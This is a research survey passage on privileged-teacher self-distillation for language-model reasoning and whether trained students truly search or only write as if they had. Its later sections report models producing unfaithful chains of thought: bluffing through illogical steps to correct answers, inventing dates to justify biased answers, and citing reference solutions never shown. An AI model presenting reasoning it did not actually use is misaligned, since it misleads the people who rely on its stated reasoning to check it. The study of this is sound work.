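| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Imitating the solutions | GRPO, best checkpoints | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
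| 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD used one short response per problem, while GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. But the checkpoints in the best-checkpoint columns were chosen by their test scores. At a fixed step 100, only the smallest model improved much, and the 4B model gained 0.2 points. AIME has thirty questions a year, so one question is worth more than three points, as Robert and Qader point out.

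Qwen3 models can write a long block of reasoning before they answer ("thinking on") or skip it ("thinking off"). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, thinking was off for the student during training but on for the teacher's scoring and for the tests.

### What the teacher's score measures

Take a token $y_n$ that the student wrote, and compare its probability with and without the solution in the prompt:

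$$u_n=\ln\frac{p(y_n\,|\,x,c,y_{<n})}{p(y_n\,|\,x,y_{<n})}.$$

The quantity $u_n$ is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, and it is positive when seeing the solution makes the token more likely. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, show that self-distillation using the KL divergence with the student's probabilities first amounts to rewarding each token by $u_n$. Other common divergences change the size of the reward but keep its sign.

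Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 10% at some point, and the copy with the solution gives it 1%. Then $u_n=\ln 0.1=-2.30$, and training makes "Wait" rarer. When Shen and colleagues computed $u_n$ for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's attempts at AIME 2025, words like "Given", "Assign" and "holds" got high scores, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" got strongly negative ones. Individual tokens scored as low as −20. These scores are accurate as predictions about a writer who has the solution and so seldom has a reason to reconsider, but the student often has a reason to.

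The scores also add up neatly. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) shows that the sum of $u_n$ over a response is the mutual information between the whole response and the solution. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule turns this into

$$\ln\frac{p(c\,|\,x,y)}{p(c\,|\,x)},$$

which is how much the student's response helps to predict the text of the solution. A response can therefore earn a high total by anticipating the reference. That isn't the same as being right. An attempt that finds another valid route may score below one that follows the reference and slips in the last line.

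Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, checked whether the scores track correctness. On AIME 2025, the scores separated right attempts from wrong ones barely better than chance, and every method the paper tried for using them as rewards did worse than GRPO alone. The scores separated attempts better on biology questions, where SDPO worked.

### Less doubt and lower scores

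In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of doubt directly. They picked 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves at most half the time and had the model answer them with different material in the prompt. They counted "epistemic tokens", ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" that often mark uncertainty.

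| What the model sees besides the problem | Correct | Length in tokens | Epistemic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Most of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from shorter responses, but the words also became rarer, from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

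To see whether this matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on either 800 correct responses written without help or 800 written with the full solution. On AIME 2024, the model scored 54.8 before training, 51.0 after training on the unaided responses, and 20.2 after training on the responses written with the solution. On the easier MATH-500 test, the scores were 92.2, 90.9 and 65.5. This is a bigger loss than Lee and colleagues found with traces written with the answer shown, and two differences might explain it. The writer here saw a whole chain of thought and could simply condense it. The resulting traces were also only a sixth as long as the unaided ones, a much bigger difference in length than in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

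The harm remained even when the student wrote its own text. Kim and colleagues trained on a pool of about 14,000 mathematics problems with a fixed teacher. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7 to 56.0, while SDPO with a teacher that saw the full solution lowered performance by about 40%. Showing the teacher only the final write-up did less damage, but the model still ended up worse than before training. SDPO also hurt Qwen3-8B with thinking on. When the teacher was slowly updated to follow the student, responses shrank faster and accuracy fell further, presumably because the teacher becomes more confident as the student does.

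Kim and colleagues then tested for a causal link by running GRPO with no informed teacher and penalising the ten words wherever they occurred, even in correct attempts. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. Suppressing such words is therefore enough to do harm, but the experiment doesn't show how much of SDPO's harm comes about that way. Because the drop was smaller, SDPO's harm may also have other causes, or, as Kim and colleagues suggest, SDPO may suppress other ways of expressing doubt that the list misses.

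SDPO still beats GRPO on chemistry, with shorter responses and fewer of these words. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the problems. The 2,400 chemistry questions come in six types, and the test questions come from the same six. In the coding benchmark where SDPO did well, the model trained and was tested on the same 131 problems. To check their explanation, they varied the number of training problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO reached high training scores quickly, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even in training. On unfamiliar tests, it did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems.

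This fits the condition under which an imitation gap disappears. If there are six kinds of question, the student can learn which method each kind needs, so it is justified in being as confident as the teacher, which it would not be on a new olympiad problem.

A teacher that sees the solution does the most harm to models that reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that OPSD damages these models, and proposed that this happens because the informed teacher penalises reconsideration. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by a related method, changing only whether the student had thinking on during training. With thinking on, the model lost 9.8 points on AIME 2024, 10.8 on AIME 2025 and 8.3 on HMMT, while its scores hardly changed with thinking off.

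Students can also pick up the more blatant habit of justifying a step by citing a reference solution they were never shown, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering the Teacher*. To counter this, they change the teacher's internal activations while it scores, to suppress mentions of the reference and encourage reconsideration. The resulting student is more accurate than one trained with plain OPSD, and it cites imaginary references no more often than the untrained model does.

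### How much comes from the solution?

Zhao and colleagues' teacher had two advantages over the student: the solution and thinking mode. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the solution while keeping thinking mode. They used 5,319 problems, each with six versions of the privileged text, ranging from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to the complete reasoning trace (4,916), all ending in the same answer. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's gains in percentage points on held-out problems from the same collection after 100 training steps and on the three competition tests after 50.

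| What the teacher sees | Held-out problems | Competition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| The right answer | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| A polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| The full reasoning trace | +2.4 | +2.3 |

A teacher that sees only the problem produces most of the gain. Also showing the teacher the polished solution adds 1.3 points on the held-out problems, a difference that isn't statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. With SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full trace added a clearer 2 points at step 50, but by step 100 all the trained students had fallen below the untrained model.

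The privileged text isn't irrelevant, though. Zhang and colleagues replaced a polished solution with an equally long one for a different problem, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. The same happened with an outline of the solution's steps. (Each comparison rests on one training run.)

They also confirmed the problem with thinking models. When the students trained with thinking on, every gain they checked became a drop in performance, in both model families and with the same teacher and texts. Thinking mode may not be the only cause, because the training loss covers only the first 1,024 tokens of a response, which is all of a short answer but only the start of a long one.

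Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined what teachers can do with the solution. They tested teachers of three sizes on problems that the model had failed twelve times in a row. Without the solution, the teachers solved at most 3% of these problems. With it, they solved 41–64%, although about a third of these successes closely reproduced the text they had been shown. When the teachers had to continue an attempt that already contained a mistake, seeing the solution raised their success rate from 49–66% to 75–89%.

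But when Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Evidently, a teacher can reach the right answer by starting over from the solution, without identifying where the student went wrong. OPSD never asks the teacher to judge an attempt, so this doesn't prove that its token scores are bad. A separate test of those scores found that, in most cases, the teacher disagreed with wrong attempts about as much as with right ones.

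Qiu and Agarwal then compared students whose teachers saw the solution with students whose teachers saw only the problem. Teachers had thinking on, and students had it off in both training and testing. Early in training, the students whose teachers saw the solution led by 1 to 2 points. After 100 steps, the other group was ahead by 1.4 points at 1.7B (within the noise), 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage". The student is learning to do with thinking off some of what the same model could already do with thinking on, which doesn't require the solution.

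### Moving away from the teacher

Arbitrage can't explain all of the gains, because He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, got large gains with thinking off for both teacher and student. When they first used OPSD's loss without the cap, the student moved closer to the teacher but wrote less and got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8 to about 9.4. With a very low cap, the opposite happened. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 26.3 to 49.6 and its responses more than doubled in length, while its divergence from the teacher, which training was supposed to reduce, increased.

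The arithmetic explains this. Suppose the next token must be "Wait" or "Thus". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives "Wait" 0.2 and "Thus" 0.8. The divergence has two terms,

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{p_S(\text{Thus})}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{p_S(\text{Wait})},$$

which start at 0.376 and −0.183. If the cap is 0.05, the first term counts as 0.05, and small changes to $p_S(\text{Thus})$ no longer make any difference. Training can then reduce the total only through the second term, by making "Wait" more likely. He and colleagues prove that the capped loss pulls the student towards a modified target, which in this example gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6. The teacher wanted 0.2.

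How often this reversal happens depends on the cap. The experiment by He and colleagues used a cap of 0.0000001, which affects almost every token that the teacher favours more than the student does. Zhang and colleagues, Qiu and Agarwal, and others give OPSD's cap as 0.05, which affects only tokens that the teacher favours much more than the student does. The experiment therefore shows that capping can cause the reversal, but not that the reversal produced the gains in the original OPSD paper.

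He and colleagues then deliberately reversed the teacher with a method called Teacher Reversal Alignment, which trains the student towards a target proportional to $p_S^2/p_T$, or a milder version of it. In the example, the full-strength target gives "Wait" a probability of 0.8. The table shows the effect on AIME 2024. Its last column comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used somewhat different sampling settings.

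| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, untrained | Thinking off, after reversal | Thinking on, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.4 | 41.0 | 51.5 |
| 4B | 23.1 | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| 8B | 27.1 | 73.8 | 75.8 |

The gains are very large, and they came with responses about four to six times as long. But the trained models still perform worse than the same models did before training with thinking turned on. This supports He and colleagues' description of the teacher as a "thinking switch", and it means that the method recovered an ability the models already had here, without adding to it.

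Solutions to unrelated problems worked nearly as well. With these in the teacher's prompt, the three models reached 40.0, 60.4 and 71.5 after 30 steps. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both kinds of solution, more than 91% changed in the same direction. Any worked solution in the prompt seems to make the model write without expressing doubt.

Longer responses alone don't raise the score much. When the teacher saw only the final answer that the student's attempt had reached, reversal lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's responses to the limit of about 32,000 tokens but improved its score by only 1.9 points. Seeing the answer mainly affects when the teacher would stop, and has much less effect on the words "wait" and "check". Full-strength reversal with solutions also has to be stopped early, because by step 60 every response had hit the length limit and accuracy was zero. All these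 results come from a single training seed.

Shen and colleagues derived the same reversal from mutual information. They add the reversed signal to GRPO's reward and switch it off when the teacher becomes too certain for its scores to be informative. Over five tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4 with GRPO, 65.7 with the reversed signal and 30.6 with the ordinary one. The smallest of their five gains over GRPO was 2.1 points, for an Olmo model that already reasons at length, as one would expect if much of the benefit comes from getting models to think longer.

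### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement goes away once the modes are written side by side.

| Qwen3 experiment | Student in training | Teacher | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | off | on | on | Gains of 0.2 to 5.4 points at step 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | off | on | on | Gains, mostly without the solution |
| Qiu and Agarwal | off | on | off | Large gains at 4B and 8B, larger without the solution |
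| Qiu and Agarwal | on | on | on | Losses of 1.9 to 3.6 points |
| He and colleagues, no cap | off | off | off | Losses |
| He and colleagues, very low cap | off | off | off | Gains, moving away from the teacher |

When the teacher's only advantage is seeing the solution, training the student to match the teacher makes the student worse. The student improves when the teacher also has thinking mode turned on, or when the loss moves the student away from the teacher in a way that isn't obvious.

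The rows where teacher and student use the same mode are the most informative. Without the solution, the two start out identical, the divergence is zero, and training changes nothing, so any effect must come from the text in the teacher's prompt. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD in this same-mode setting, with thinking on. This variant discounts whatever the teacher would predict from the solution alone and ties the rest to the original model. It ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models. The gain is modest, but it is good evidence against He and colleagues' strongest claim, that privileged teachers never pass on anything from the solution.

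The results with unrelated solutions support the same conclusion when separated by whether the student moves towards or away from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the teacher a solution to a different problem lowers performance by about 2 points when the student moves towards the teacher, but it hardly matters when the student moves away. Any worked solution apparently makes the teacher less hesitant, and the right one also provides some useful content. This complicates the mutual-information account, because part of $u_n$ reflects the presence of a solution and depends little on its content. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* proposes subtracting a generic part of this kind by comparing each token's score with the average score it would get if the prompt contained a different problem.

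The evidence on words of doubt conflicts. Kim and colleagues made a model worse by penalising them. Zhang and colleagues removed or reduced the loss wherever the student had written such a word. This should have protected the words, but neither accuracy nor the use of these words changed much. They also found that the teacher penalises the words whether the student trains with thinking on or off, though performance falls in one setting and rises in the other.

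The two experiments aren't exact opposites, however. Zhang and colleagues made the change in the setting where students were improving, so there was little damage to prevent. Their edit also leaves the loss in place everywhere else, including at points where the student might have written "wait" but didn't. Settling the matter would require protecting these words in a student that trains with thinking on and checking whether its accuracy holds up.

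### What to show the teacher

If a full solution makes the teacher overconfident, a vaguer text might work better. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model reduce each solution to a named strategy, a description of the problem that doesn't commit to a method, or just a category, such as the branch of mathematics and the kind of object involved. These hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solution, and were not supposed to contain the answer.

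The 4B model's best scores on three tests averaged 63.4 with the full solution and 64.8 with the method-free description. The 8B model's averaged 66.7 with the full solution and 68.2 with the named strategy. At both sizes, the bare answer came within 0.2 points of the full solution, and the description and the category both kept an average advantage in repeated runs. At 1.7B, the full solution did best, narrowly ahead of the category.

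A student can usually work out a problem's category from the problem itself, so a teacher who relies on the category gives advice the student could have justified. This could explain why the hints do well. But a teacher who sees only a category is also very close to one who sees nothing, and in these experiments, too, the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. Given what Zhang and colleagues and Qiu and Agarwal found with that setup, the hints may do well mainly because they interfere less.

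Plans and partial traces show no clear pattern either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordered list of key steps raised accuracy on held-out problems by 2.8 points, a gain between those from the full trace and the polished solution. Using only the opening of the full trace brought no clear gain with thinking on, but with thinking off, students scored 8 to 11 points higher than with the complete trace.

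Qiu and Agarwal ran a small pilot that used critiques to help a teacher that misses errors. A stronger model marked the mistake in a failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher used this critique and the solution to write a correction, and the student then trained on that correction. The student got steadily better at predicting such corrections, but it recovered from errors by itself no better than a student trained with ordinary OPSD. The pilot could hardly have detected an improvement, because it had only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of those right.

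The teacher can also see a solution that the student wrote. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) have the student attempt each problem several times. The teacher then sees the shortest correct attempt while it scores the longest wrong one. This requires no outside solution, and the student can already write the correct attempt unaided. Adding this method to GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average from 64.0 to 65.6, compared with 64.8 for OPSD. OPSD remained better overall for the smaller models. One weakness is that the shortest correct attempt may well have skipped steps and reached the answer by luck, in which case the student would learn to skip steps too.

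### Agents that act on what they never saw

*Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) introduced LEAP, a method for training language-model agents on tasks such as finding household objects in a text game. After the student acts, a teacher that sees the hidden state, such as where each object is, corrects the student's reasoning and actions. The student trains on the corrections and tries again. LEAP limits the teacher to corrections that the student could plausibly produce with its own information. Choudhury and Sodhi treat this limit as a trade-off, since tightening it makes the corrections easier to learn but lower in quality.

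OPSD has no such constraint, and the consequences are easy to see with agents. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated set of apps. Given an instruction to fetch a list of music recommendations, count the artists and submit the most frequent one, the model does so in two turns. After OPSD, the student tried the task without the instruction. It also took two turns and finished just as confidently, but it looked up playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable to which it had never assigned a value. An agent's unjustified step changes the environment in which it has to take the next one, whereas an unjustified sentence in written mathematics may do no harm. Some of the distilled agents ended up worse than the untrained model.

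Su and colleagues instead keep the privileged information in the prompt. When most attempts at a task fail, another model reads them and writes a short instruction. The student tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and GRPO trains on these new attempts with the instruction still there. The loss doesn't use a teacher's probabilities. This method beat plain GRPO by a relative 7% to 58% on the simulated apps and on real software bugs, with three different students.

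They also looked at what the student retains without the instruction. For each turn in a successful attempt, they compared the probability of the student's action with and without the instruction. In 78% of these attempts, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total difference, typically the turn where the student made a call it never found by itself. They estimate that nearly all of the unaided student's improvement came from the other turns, such as fixing a date format or retrying a filter. The student gets better at finishing the task but still has to discover that call on its own.

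## Does the student learn to search, or to write as if it had searched?

A student that opens with the right method may have found it by trying several, or it may have made one lucky guess. The text can look the same either way. It counts as a faked discovery if two conditions hold:

1. The text presents a result as something that the steps shown have found.
2. The writer did not get the result from those steps.

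The result can be the final answer or a choice along the way, such as which method to use. The writer may have read it somewhere, guessed it, or worked it out by a calculation that isn't on the page. The result can be correct, and nobody needs to intend to deceive. To lie, a writer must believe the statement is false, but a student that copies informed demonstrators may have no belief about where its steps come from.

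An honest guess fails the first condition, because "it may be 7, so I'll try that first" claims no derivation. An unfaithful explanation is a broader category, covering anything a model leaves out or misreports about how it reached an answer, even a right one. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had to count bananas in a basket. It wrote the impossible equation $y=2\times y$, used $y=2\times 70$ in a later line without mentioning the change, and ended with the right answer. The explanation is unfaithful at that point, but the calculation on the page is still, apart from one slip, the one that gives the answer. (If GPT-4o had memorised the answer, which Arcuschin and colleagues think likely in such cases, it would be a faked discovery after all.)

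Polished proofs are a harder case. The mathematician George Pólya objected to proofs whose decisive step seems to come from nowhere, so that a reader can check the proof but can't see how anyone would have thought of it. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, the polished solution computes 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. A search program given the same numbers went through 31 operations before it reached 18 by a different route. Yet every step of the polished solution begins with "Exploring Operation", even though the solution tries no alternatives.

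A published proof is meant to show only that the theorem follows from the steps. Mathematicians know that the author has left out the search, so the first condition fails and nothing is faked. If the three Countdown lines appear in a chain of thought, however, a reader takes "exploring" literally, as a report of a search. A student trained on such lines learns the wording without the shared understanding that makes it harmless in a proof, where readers know the search was left out.

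### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting faked discoveries from students of informed demonstrators goes like this:

1. The demonstrator took some steps because it knew the answer.
2. Training makes the student more likely to produce those steps.
3. The student can't compute the answer by the point where the steps rely on it.
4. Therefore the student produces steps of the same kind, with content it has no grounds for.

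The first premise holds for fewer steps than it might seem to, because a writer can see an answer without using it. When Lee and colleagues told a model to derive the solution before stating the answer, most of the harm from showing it the answer disappeared.

A step can also come from the answer and still be one the student has reason to take. *Guided stream of search*, a method from *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), starts with a model's own failed search. It inserts the next step of a known solution at a point where the search could have tried it, deletes the rest of the original search, and lets the model continue from there. This is a faked discovery by the definition above, because a program supplied the step and the text presents it as the model's own. But the student was already trying options at that point, so it needs no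 special reason to try one more.

The second premise describes imitation. The reinforcement learning that usually follows should weaken unsupported steps when they lead to wrong answers, but it won't when they happen to lead to right ones.

Most of the evidence concerns the third premise. This premise is certainly true for a lock with a hidden code. But a Countdown puzzle or a chess position determines its own answer, just as 8633 determines its factors, so the student may be able to work out the answer before writing the step. If it can't, it may learn an easier rule that fits most of the training data, or it may bluff. The argument also doesn't cover searches the student learned elsewhere, and AI systems have proved theorems that no demonstrator could have shown them.

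### Working it out silently

Chess gives the best evidence against the third premise. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position of 10 million human games. Stockfish searched possible continuations for a twentieth of a second per move. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these 15 billion estimates from the position and the move. It plays the move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's replies.

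The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only about 1% of the puzzles started from positions in the network's training data, so it must have learned a way of evaluating new positions that does much of what Stockfish's search does. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 412 points below Stockfish, which corresponds to scoring about 9 points in 100 games against it.

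Part of the remaining gap comes from completely won positions, where many moves look equally good and the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, so the rated games include a little real search.

The training targets also gave more information than a demonstrator's moves would. A smaller network trained to predict a value for every legal move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of data, since one position yields about thirty values but only one best move.

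Some models even switch answers without writing out any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal numbers. In 32% of cases, a model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another, which was correct 52% of the time. Accuracy was 34% higher in the cases with a switch, although those questions may have been easier.

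Neither kind of model gives reasons for its answers, so neither misrepresents how it found them. If a language model solved a problem internally and then described a search it hadn't made, the description would be false, but the answer would be as reliable as the internal calculation that produced it.

### Taking a shortcut

A student can also fail to learn a calculation that is well within its ability. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used a puzzle in which several arms lead away from a central point. The student gets a shuffled list of the connections, the centre, and the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that end. The only hard part is choosing the right arm, which anyone can do by tracing the connections back from the end.

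The recorded path begins with the correct arm because whoever wrote it knew where that arm led. During training, the student sees the true path so far when it predicts each point, so it can find every point after the first by looking up where the previous one leads. It learns this quickly, and from then on it can learn to plan only from predicting the first point.

That one point gives the network little to learn from. Suppose tracing an arm backwards takes four operations, and the network could learn any of ten candidates for each. Only one of the $10^4$ combinations gives the right first point, and a network that gets three operations right does no better than one that gets none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a general version of this, in which the time needed to learn grows exponentially with the number of operations.

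Their models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new puzzles with $d$ arms, they were right about one time in $d$, as if they had picked an arm at random. When the experimenters supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end. Every connection they wrote was real, but they chose the first point without working out which arm was correct.

Reversing the recorded paths, so that they ran from the goal to the centre, solved the problem even for models trained from scratch. The reversed path contains the same points, but in an order in which someone who didn't know the answer could have found them.

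Bachmann and Nagarajan took this as evidence of a deeper flaw in next-token training. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that an ordinary next-token model could learn the task on small graphs if some of the earlier points were hidden or replaced during training. This worked because training then required the model to look up several connections in a row. These changes worked less well on larger graphs, but the success on small graphs is enough to refute the claim that such models can't learn the task.

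Changing the objective also works. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. With two arms, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it had, while predicting one extra token gave 100% with half a million examples. They explained the improvement using a simplified model, in which the network first looked at the goal and then worked backwards. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) solves the puzzle almost every time with another objective.

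The benefit of predicting several tokens at once depends on the problem. On 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by training the model to predict seven tokens at once. On Countdown, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. All these students learned from finished solutions, so whether a student works out the first step or guesses it can depend as much on the training objective as on what the demonstrator knew.

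### Bluffing

Bluffing is easiest to see when a model reaches a right answer by reasoning that could not have led there. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 215 problems from the Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. They searched the correct answers for clearly illogical steps that the model relied on without admitting any gap. An automatic grader checked each step against eight questions, and the researchers then read whatever it flagged.

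In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, summed an infinite series with a formula that doesn't apply because the series diverges. It reached the right answer and never mentioned the problem. When the same model graded this solution in a separate conversation, it labelled the step illogical. Memorised answers don't explain all such cases, because the method also found 14 on problems from the December 2024 exam, which took place after the model's training data ended.

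Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't proved that the models took shortcuts rather than making honest mistakes that happened to lead to correct answers. Their grader also flagged 73 of 2,817 steps in genuine olympiad solutions, presumably because those solutions are so terse. They therefore checked its results by hand. They suspect that Qwen 72B, a weaker model from Alibaba, may simply have been bad at the mathematics.

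The cause is also unknown. Copying polished solutions would produce steps like these, but so would reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer. In the Qwen and DeepSeek families, but not in the Claude family, the models trained to reason at length wrote such steps more often than the ordinary ones. The Qwen and DeepSeek results fit the second explanation.

A second experiment needed no judgement about mathematical steps. It asked models 7,400 pairs of questions such as whether Buffalo has a larger area than the Chilean town of Lota, with the places swapped in the second question. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of pairs got mostly the same answer both ways, in line with a general bias towards yes or no. Asked to compare the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said yes 25 times out of 25 in one order and 23 times out of 25 in the other, and gave one film different dates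 to suit. The text presents the answer as the outcome of comparing dates, but the answer seems to have come first. (Perhaps the wording of a question merely affects which date the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think this less likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before it started to reason.)

### Showing the search or only the solution

If copying solutions teaches a student to skip the search, copying searches should work better. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues trained two identical 250-million-parameter models from scratch on the same 500,000 Countdown problems. One copied the shortest correct solutions, while the other copied whole searches by twelve simple programs, including the dead ends. The programs never reached the target in 43% of these searches.

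The copy trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems, while the copy trained on solutions solved 25.7%, even though the second had seen far more correct answers. The first copy also seems to have actually searched. Only 0.8% of the positions it explored were invalid, and its order of exploration didn't closely match that of any single program it had copied. After further training on its own successes, it solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve programs had solved.

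The comparison isn't quite fair, because a search can try dozens of combinations in one response, while a solution tries only one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by letting the solution-trained model make many independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and comparing the models at equal compute. The solution-trained model now did better on Countdown at every level of compute, but the search-trained model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which had about 60 cells to fill.

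Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the Countdown result. First, the search-trained model had copied one program, including its inefficiencies, and made mistakes on the same problems as the program. The solution-trained model was not exposed to those inefficiencies and usually found the answer within ten attempts. Second, making the search-trained model write out every step seems to have made it less likely to do easy steps silently. When they cut the last step from each search in the training data, the search-trained model did about as well as the solution-trained one.

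They explain Sudoku's different result mainly by the depth of its search. A Countdown solution has only three operations, so a fresh attempt is short, whereas restarting a Sudoku throws away a lot of correct work. The program that generated the training data was also much better at Sudoku, solving 98% of the puzzles compared with 57% for Countdown. On Countdown, larger models that copied the program did no better than smaller ones.

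Making many attempts helps only if something can recognise a correct one. In both games a few lines of code can do that, but checking a long proof may be nearly as hard as finding it. The solution-trained student has learned to make good guesses, not to search in the ordinary sense. The experimenters do the searching by sampling its guesses and checking them.

Reinforcement learning then changed the ranking again. After training with GRPO on problems it had already seen, the search-trained model solved nearly 70% of new Countdown problems, more than the program it had learned from, and its searches became less like that program's. The solution-trained model improved greatly on its first attempts, solving just over 40% of the problems, but its attempts became so alike that more attempts helped little. So copying a mediocre search can be worthwhile if reinforcement learning follows, since it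 gives the model something to improve.

### Traces with wrong answers

Written mathematics rarely includes a record of the search, so experiments there usually compare human solutions with model-written traces. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times without seeing the answer. Where both existed, they kept one attempt with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, and trained smaller models on each kind. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that Gemma-2-2B reached during training.

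| Test | Human solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | none available | 16 | 36 |

The model learned more from traces that all end in wrong answers than from correct human solutions. When Chandra and colleagues had the large model reword the human solutions without adding anything, the score on MATH-500 rose from 17 to 20, and for the larger Gemma-2-9B from 30 to 37, above the 34 it reached with right-answer traces. Rewording doesn't add a search or explain where a step came from, so at least part of the problem with human solutions is that their style is unfamiliar to the student, not that their writers already knew the answer.

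Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces closely and found that six had only minor faults, while four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One of those four counted the ways to choose four courses out of six when English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. It got the correct answer, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, but it described the second and third cases as choosing one more course out of three, when the problem requires two. Both choices can be made in 3 ways, so a filter that checks only the final answer keeps the trace.

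A student can learn only so much from bad reasoning. The large model wrote deliberately nonsensical solutions with invented formulas, and training on these alone lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 12% to 8%. Right answers in the training data also mattered a great deal on Countdown, which gives no credit for near misses.

### Whether "wait" does any work

Long chains of thought are full of phrases like "wait" and "maybe". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when a model learns from traces without them. They told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 traces with correct answers, and trained the same model on those. The scores are percentages correct on the 30-question AIME 2024 exam.

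| Model | Before | After | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
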